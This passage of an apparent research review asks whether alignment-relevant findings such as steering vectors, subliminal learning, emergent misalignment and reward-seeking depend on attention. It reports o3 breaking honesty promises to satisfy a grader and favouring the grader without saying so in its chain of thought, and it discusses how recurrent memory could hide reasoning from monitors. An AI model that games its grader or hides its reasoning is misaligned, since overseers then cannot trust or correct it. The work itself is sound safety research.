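These models learned from artificial facts rather than text. He, Zhang and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to transformers with separate weights in each layer. They did not test a model without attention, so the experiment can't show whether attention causes the difference between the two positions.

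### What finished models can show

Pretrained Mamba learns from examples in its prompt, so in-context learning does not require attention. A pretrained model's failure is harder to interpret, because developers choose the data, architecture and training procedure together, and any of them could be the cause. For example, Codestral-Mamba and the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 have nearly the same design, but Codestral-Mamba retrieved phone numbers so much better that Yarden and colleagues tested it mostly on phone books of 400 entries instead of 150. Codestral-Mamba was trained on different data and tuned to follow instructions, and either difference could explain the gap.

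Matched training runs remove much of this uncertainty, but each comparison uses a single training recipe. Waleffe and colleagues trained Mamba with the transformer's settings after checking at a smaller scale that similar settings suited both, and Merrill and colleagues mostly kept Olmo 3's settings. These recipes may favour transformers, which makes the hybrids' advantages more convincing and leaves some doubt about how much of pure Mamba's weakness is permanent.

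These matched runs also keep the data the same, so they cannot show how much the data contributes. Unlike the small experiments, none of them includes models trained on texts that differ only in burstiness or task diversity. The effect of attention therefore cannot be compared with the effect of data at this scale.

For grokking, even the comparison of architectures is missing. Muckatira and colleagues' test uses only the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, so researchers could run it on a Mamba model and a transformer during matched training. If both showed the same lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, attention would be an unlikely cause.

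## Which alignment-relevant phenomena are specific to attention

In-context learning and grokking both occur without attention, so other findings about transformers may also hold for models that lack it. Alignment researchers rely on findings about how training produces unwanted behaviour and on methods for detecting or changing that behaviour. Most of these come from work on transformers, but researchers have tested several in other networks.

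We label a phenomenon "shown without attention" if it occurs in models without attention, unless there is good evidence that it is "attention-favoured". We label it "untested" if the known experiments cover only models with attention.

### Attention sinks and attention patterns

In many transformers, the first token of a text is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention even when it is unimportant. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in their standard transformer received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

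The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant, a head can't give them all a weight of zero, so it puts most of its weight on a token that has little effect on its output. Suppose a head reads 1,000 tokens and gives the first a score of 10 and the others a score of 0. The first token's weight is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the computation.

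Qiu and colleagues gave each head a more direct way to add nothing. They multiplied its output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the layer's input, W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. With the gate, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Each head needs its own gate for this to work well. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the first token still received 30.1% of the attention when all heads shared one gate. The paper also describes another remedy, replacing the softmax with a function that can return zero. According to the paper, the evidence on gating comes from models with up to 15 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for the largest current models.

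Attention sinks are specific to attention, because a model without attention weights can't have them. They appear when the weights must add up to one and the head has no other way to keep its output close to zero, so attention alone does not produce them.

Researchers also use attention weights to explain a model's answers by treating the tokens with the largest weights as the ones the model used. This method requires attention by definition. The nearest equivalent in a state-space model is to calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a layer's output, as Bick and colleagues did when they looked for gather-and-aggregate heads.

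Attention sinks are one reason to distrust explanations based on attention patterns, even in a transformer, since a head with 96% of its weight on the first token may be doing nothing. Gating mostly removes this problem but creates a similar one, because a head can put 80% of its weight on one token while its gate reduces the output to almost zero. Interpreting attention patterns in a gated model therefore requires checking the gates too.

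### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested the method on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer letter. One letter matched the behaviour and the other matched its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference in activations h at that letter:

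v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)

They then added a multiple of v while the model answered new questions. The seven behaviours included hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and "survival instinct", a preference for not being shut down or changed.

The closest comparison was between a Mamba with 2.8 billion weights and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, pretrained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had very little effect on sycophancy in either. Among larger models, steering also had less effect on RWKV than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, but its effect on RWKV was more consistent.

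This is weak evidence that attention makes steering more effective. The difference between Mamba and BTLM is small, and Paulo and colleagues reported the largest effect across layers, which makes the comparison more sensitive to chance.

Recurrent models can also be easier to steer in one respect, because researchers can change their memory as well as their activations. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's memory only at the last token before its reply, using the difference between instructions to write in French and in English. The model then told a story about dogs in French. Steering the memory and activations together worked only slightly better than steering one of them, perhaps because changing the activations already affects the memory.

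Wang and colleagues found that function vectors steer Mamba but hardly affect Mamba-2, so a steering method that works on one recurrent design may not work on another.

### Reading hidden knowledge

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. If such probes worked reliably, they could help people supervise models on questions they can't check themselves.

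They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on a range of yes-or-no tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Probing method | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
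|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

On average, the probes did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer, but results differed greatly between tasks. On Mamba, all six methods scored 0.97 or 0.98 for judging whether a text was positive, but only about 0.5 for modular addition. In a related test, the team tried to use unusual probe outputs to detect when a model was answering as Bob, which worked slightly better on the transformer.

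Steering and probing probably carry over to Mamba and RWKV because both methods use the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. These recurrent models have one too. The tuned lens, which uses the residual stream to read a model's provisional next-token prediction from a middle layer, also worked on both. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace individual circuits, but later studies have used such methods on state-space models and found some different circuits.

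### Superposition

A network represents features in superposition when it stores more of them than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. This is one reason why single units in a network are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with small networks that have no attention:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network has to compress a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct it as x′.

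The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and the output is (0, 1). Both outputs are correct. If both features are present, they cancel and the network loses both. When each feature occurs independently 10% of the time, this happens for 1% of inputs. When each occurs half the time, it happens for 25%, and storing just one feature may be better.

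Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all features were common. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions forming a pentagon. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the data determined whether superposition appeared.

Superposition therefore doesn't need attention, and the same pressure should exist in any network with more useful features than dimensions. These small networks can't show how much a large recurrent language model relies on superposition.

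### Goal misgeneralization

An agent's goal misgeneralizes when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed this in agents that used convolutional networks without attention. One agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

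During training, running to the right and going for the coin earned the same reward. The character task used to study in-context learning is similarly ambiguous, since a network can succeed by using the context or by memorizing labels. Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem without changing the network, by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

Several goals can fit an agent's training equally well, whatever its architecture. Which goal the agent learns may still depend on the architecture, but comparing convolutional agents with each other can't test this.

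### Reward-seeking

A language model is reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores answers during training or testing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes reward-seeking as another case of right answers for the wrong reasons, like the coin agent's. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

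To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and the developers prefer honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how much the model relies on its beliefs about the grader. They applied this to OpenAI's o3 at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest:

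| Point in training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's preference for the grader's side, averaged across 14 coding tests, also grew during the run. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

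The architecture did not change during the o3 run, so training must have caused the increase. The experiments include no model without attention, so they don't show whether attention is necessary.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) offer a more general account in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward does not target. In its simplest form, the equation is

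change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait in an answer, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers refer to the grader, and that one round of training multiplies their probability by 1.2 relative to the others. The share rises to 0.12/1.02, or 11.8%. After ten such rounds it is about 41%, even if nobody meant to reward references to the grader.

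Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely tracked how language models changed during training. The simple equation holds for any architecture, but architecture can still affect the outcome because it influences which answers a model gives and how training changes their probabilities.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences works in many environments, so they expect further training to reinforce it. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this. Reward-seeking reasoning became dominant if the training was varied enough, even when it was rare at the start. Like task diversity in the regression experiments, varied training favours a strategy that works across tasks, although here that strategy may be unwanted.

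### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's output that has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this by instructing a language model to love owls and having it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that received only numbers from a cat-loving teacher and later answered a question with "Purrfect!"

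Cloud and colleagues proved that a basic form of this can occur in any neural network. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on x by gradient descent on the squared error, its weights move in the direction

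JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move at all, whatever x is. The proof covers small steps from a shared starting point and does not involve attention.

They also demonstrated the effect in an MLP that recognizes handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits in the usual way. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, but it then recognized more than half of the test digits. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similar experiments with an MLP and convolutional networks, so subliminal learning doesn't require attention.

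The mechanism may differ in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same way on every input, like a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers then gives the student a similar vector. When they undid the student's change along this direction, more than half of the effect disappeared.

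This explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, the steering vector had no effect on the original model's preferences, and subliminal learning failed for all four.

Blank and colleagues' evidence comes from language models, so the mechanism may not apply to the MLP. The training conditions also differ. Cloud and colleagues' proof covers plain gradient descent, which failed to produce the steering vector in the language models. A few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and training worked only with an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. The two results are compatible because the proof establishes which way the student moves but not how far. Blank and colleagues also found that the trait transferred only when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) rather than the whole model.

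Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and the student must start with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because otherwise the student would not link the same patterns in the data to the same traits. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, including between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B in both directions. This reported transfer is stronger evidence than the theoretical argument, although transfer may be weaker or rarer when the starting weights differ. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trait can pass between a transformer and a recurrent model.

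### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about its wishes. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of harmful answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected to show the effect, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

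Misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code is hard to compare across architectures because many transformers don't show it reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two runs each, and only two models became misaligned in both runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67). If a Mamba model with a few billion weights stayed aligned after the same training, that would be little evidence about attention, because a transformer of that size would probably have stayed aligned too.

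Other training data can produce emergent misalignment more readily in small models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including a model with only 0.5 billion weights. With new datasets, small models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A test of a recurrent model should use data like this, which reliably produces the effect in transformers of the same size.

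The nearest thing to such a test is in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a hybrid, Qwen3.5-27B, and five other models on harmful data.

In one comparison, Li, Dai and colleagues trained four models on insecure code. All four then gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data. The researchers measured resemblance by distance in each model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.86 in Qwen3.5 and between −0.64 and −0.84 in the three transformers. Adding a random token to a question could also change the average harmfulness of Qwen3.5's answers by about 70 points on a 100-point scale, so some of its answers must have been very harmful. The researchers were not comparing architectures, and they don't give a separate rate of misaligned answers for Qwen3.5.

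Some hybrids are less susceptible than others. In a small informal test, Nemotron 3 Nano, which combines Mamba and attention layers, never gave more than 0.6% misaligned answers after training on insecure code. But the Mamba layers may have nothing to do with this result, because the model also divides its MLPs into many experts and the test had only one run per setting.

Both hybrids contain full attention, and there seems to be no published test of emergent misalignment in a pure state-space model, so whether it occurs without attention appears untested.

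There is much better evidence that the data and the length of training matter. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length.

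Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have left the model with at least 90% of the task learned and no significant misalignment. They note an earlier comparison with grokking, since both involve a change in behaviour after a model has mostly learned its task.

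### Readable chains of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can monitor this chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer must do some of its reasoning in text to solve hard problems. A transformer with 60 layers can apply only 60 layers in sequence per token. If a problem needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, the model must write down some intermediate results and read them back.

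This argument depends only indirectly on attention. It depends directly on a limit on serial depth, the number of steps a model can carry out in sequence without writing anything. In an LSTM, each memory update depends non-linearly on the previous memory, so 1,000 tokens can involve 1,000 hidden steps in sequence. Such a model could in principle reason at length in its memory while writing meaningless filler.

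Mamba is closer to a transformer in this respect. As Paulo and colleagues explain, Mamba and RWKV use only associative memory updates, which can be grouped in any way. This allows fast parallel training but limits hidden depth. A computer can combine 1,024 such updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A layer that processes 1,024 tokens therefore does the equivalent of about ten sequential steps.

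Attention does not guarantee limited serial depth. A looped transformer has attention but applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more hidden steps before producing each token. To judge whether a new design weakens the case for monitoring, one should look at its serial depth rather than at whether it has attention.

A model with limited serial depth can still leave reasoning out of its chain of thought. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but chose the action that favoured it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, the model favoured the grader without mentioning it. Limited serial depth makes a model write down some of its work on long problems, but this choice probably took few steps.

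### Classification of the phenomena

The table lists where researchers have demonstrated each phenomenon and the main thing that remains uncertain.

| Phenomenon | Demonstrated in | Class | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | Transformers with softmax attention | Attention-specific | Whether gates remove them in the largest models |
| Explanations from attention patterns | Models with attention | Attention-specific, by definition | Whether the weights reflect what the model uses |
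| Steering vectors | Transformers, Mamba, RWKV | Shown without attention | Why function vectors hardly steer Mamba-2 |
| Reading hidden knowledge | Transformers, Mamba | Shown without attention | Whether it works on knowledge the model acquired naturally |
| Superposition | Small networks with one hidden layer | Shown without attention | How much large recurrent models use it |
| Goal misgeneralization | Convolutional agents | Shown without attention | Whether architecture affects which goal an agent learns |
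| Subliminal learning | Transformers, MLPs, convolutional networks | Shown without attention | Whether it occurs in recurrent language models |
| Emergent misalignment | Transformers, one hybrid | Untested | Whether a pure state-space model shows it |
| Reward-seeking | o3, gpt-oss-120b | Untested | Whether the same training has this effect without attention |
| Readable chains of thought | Transformers | Untested | How much reasoning a recurrent memory can hide |

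None of these phenomena counts as attention-favoured, mainly because so few matched comparisons exist. Steering comes closest, but the evidence is one small difference between two models. The evidence is clearer that attention alone is not enough to produce these phenomena. For example, a gated transformer has almost no attention sink, and most of the open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment did not become consistently misaligned.

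### Whether alignment findings transfer

One could argue that alignment findings will generally transfer to other architectures because in-context learning and grokking did. Most alignment findings, like those two, come from transformers partly because researchers happened to study transformers. Many of the likely causes are also common to all trained networks. For instance, ambiguous rewards can mislead any agent, and any network with too few dimensions for its features can benefit from superposition.

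The table gives this argument some support, because researchers found all five of the phenomena they looked for in networks without attention. But the sample is small, and failed experiments are less likely to be published. Most of the successes also come from small networks. They show that a phenomenon can occur without attention, but not how often it will occur in a large model, which a developer needs to know.

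A stronger objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes inside different networks. Subliminal learning may be an example, because the evidence for a steering vector comes from language models and may not apply to the MLP. If the mechanisms differ, blocking such vectors might prevent subliminal learning in one network but not the other.

Associative recall is a clearer example. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that a transformer and Mamba store the link between key and value at different positions. A monitoring tool that checks the position where the transformer stores the link would miss it in Mamba, even though both models usually give the right answer.

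Tools that act on a model's internals can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B, a transformer, on bad medical advice, after which 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a direction associated with misalignment in that model reduced the rate to 1.3%. When they instead used the corresponding direction from a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. If a tool can increase misalignment after a change in the fine-tuning data, its success on transformers is weak evidence that it will work on a recurrent model.

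The objection applies less to tests that use only a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' method compares the answers of two fine-tuned copies, so researchers could apply it to Mamba without understanding its internals. Among tools that read internals, those that use the residual stream are the most likely to work on recurrent models, which have one too. But a recurrent model also keeps information in its memory, which a probe on the residual stream may miss.

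This problem already affects hybrid models that are in use. In Qwen3.5, for example, attention patterns don't directly show what the recurrent layers hold in memory, so a monitor also has to cover that memory.
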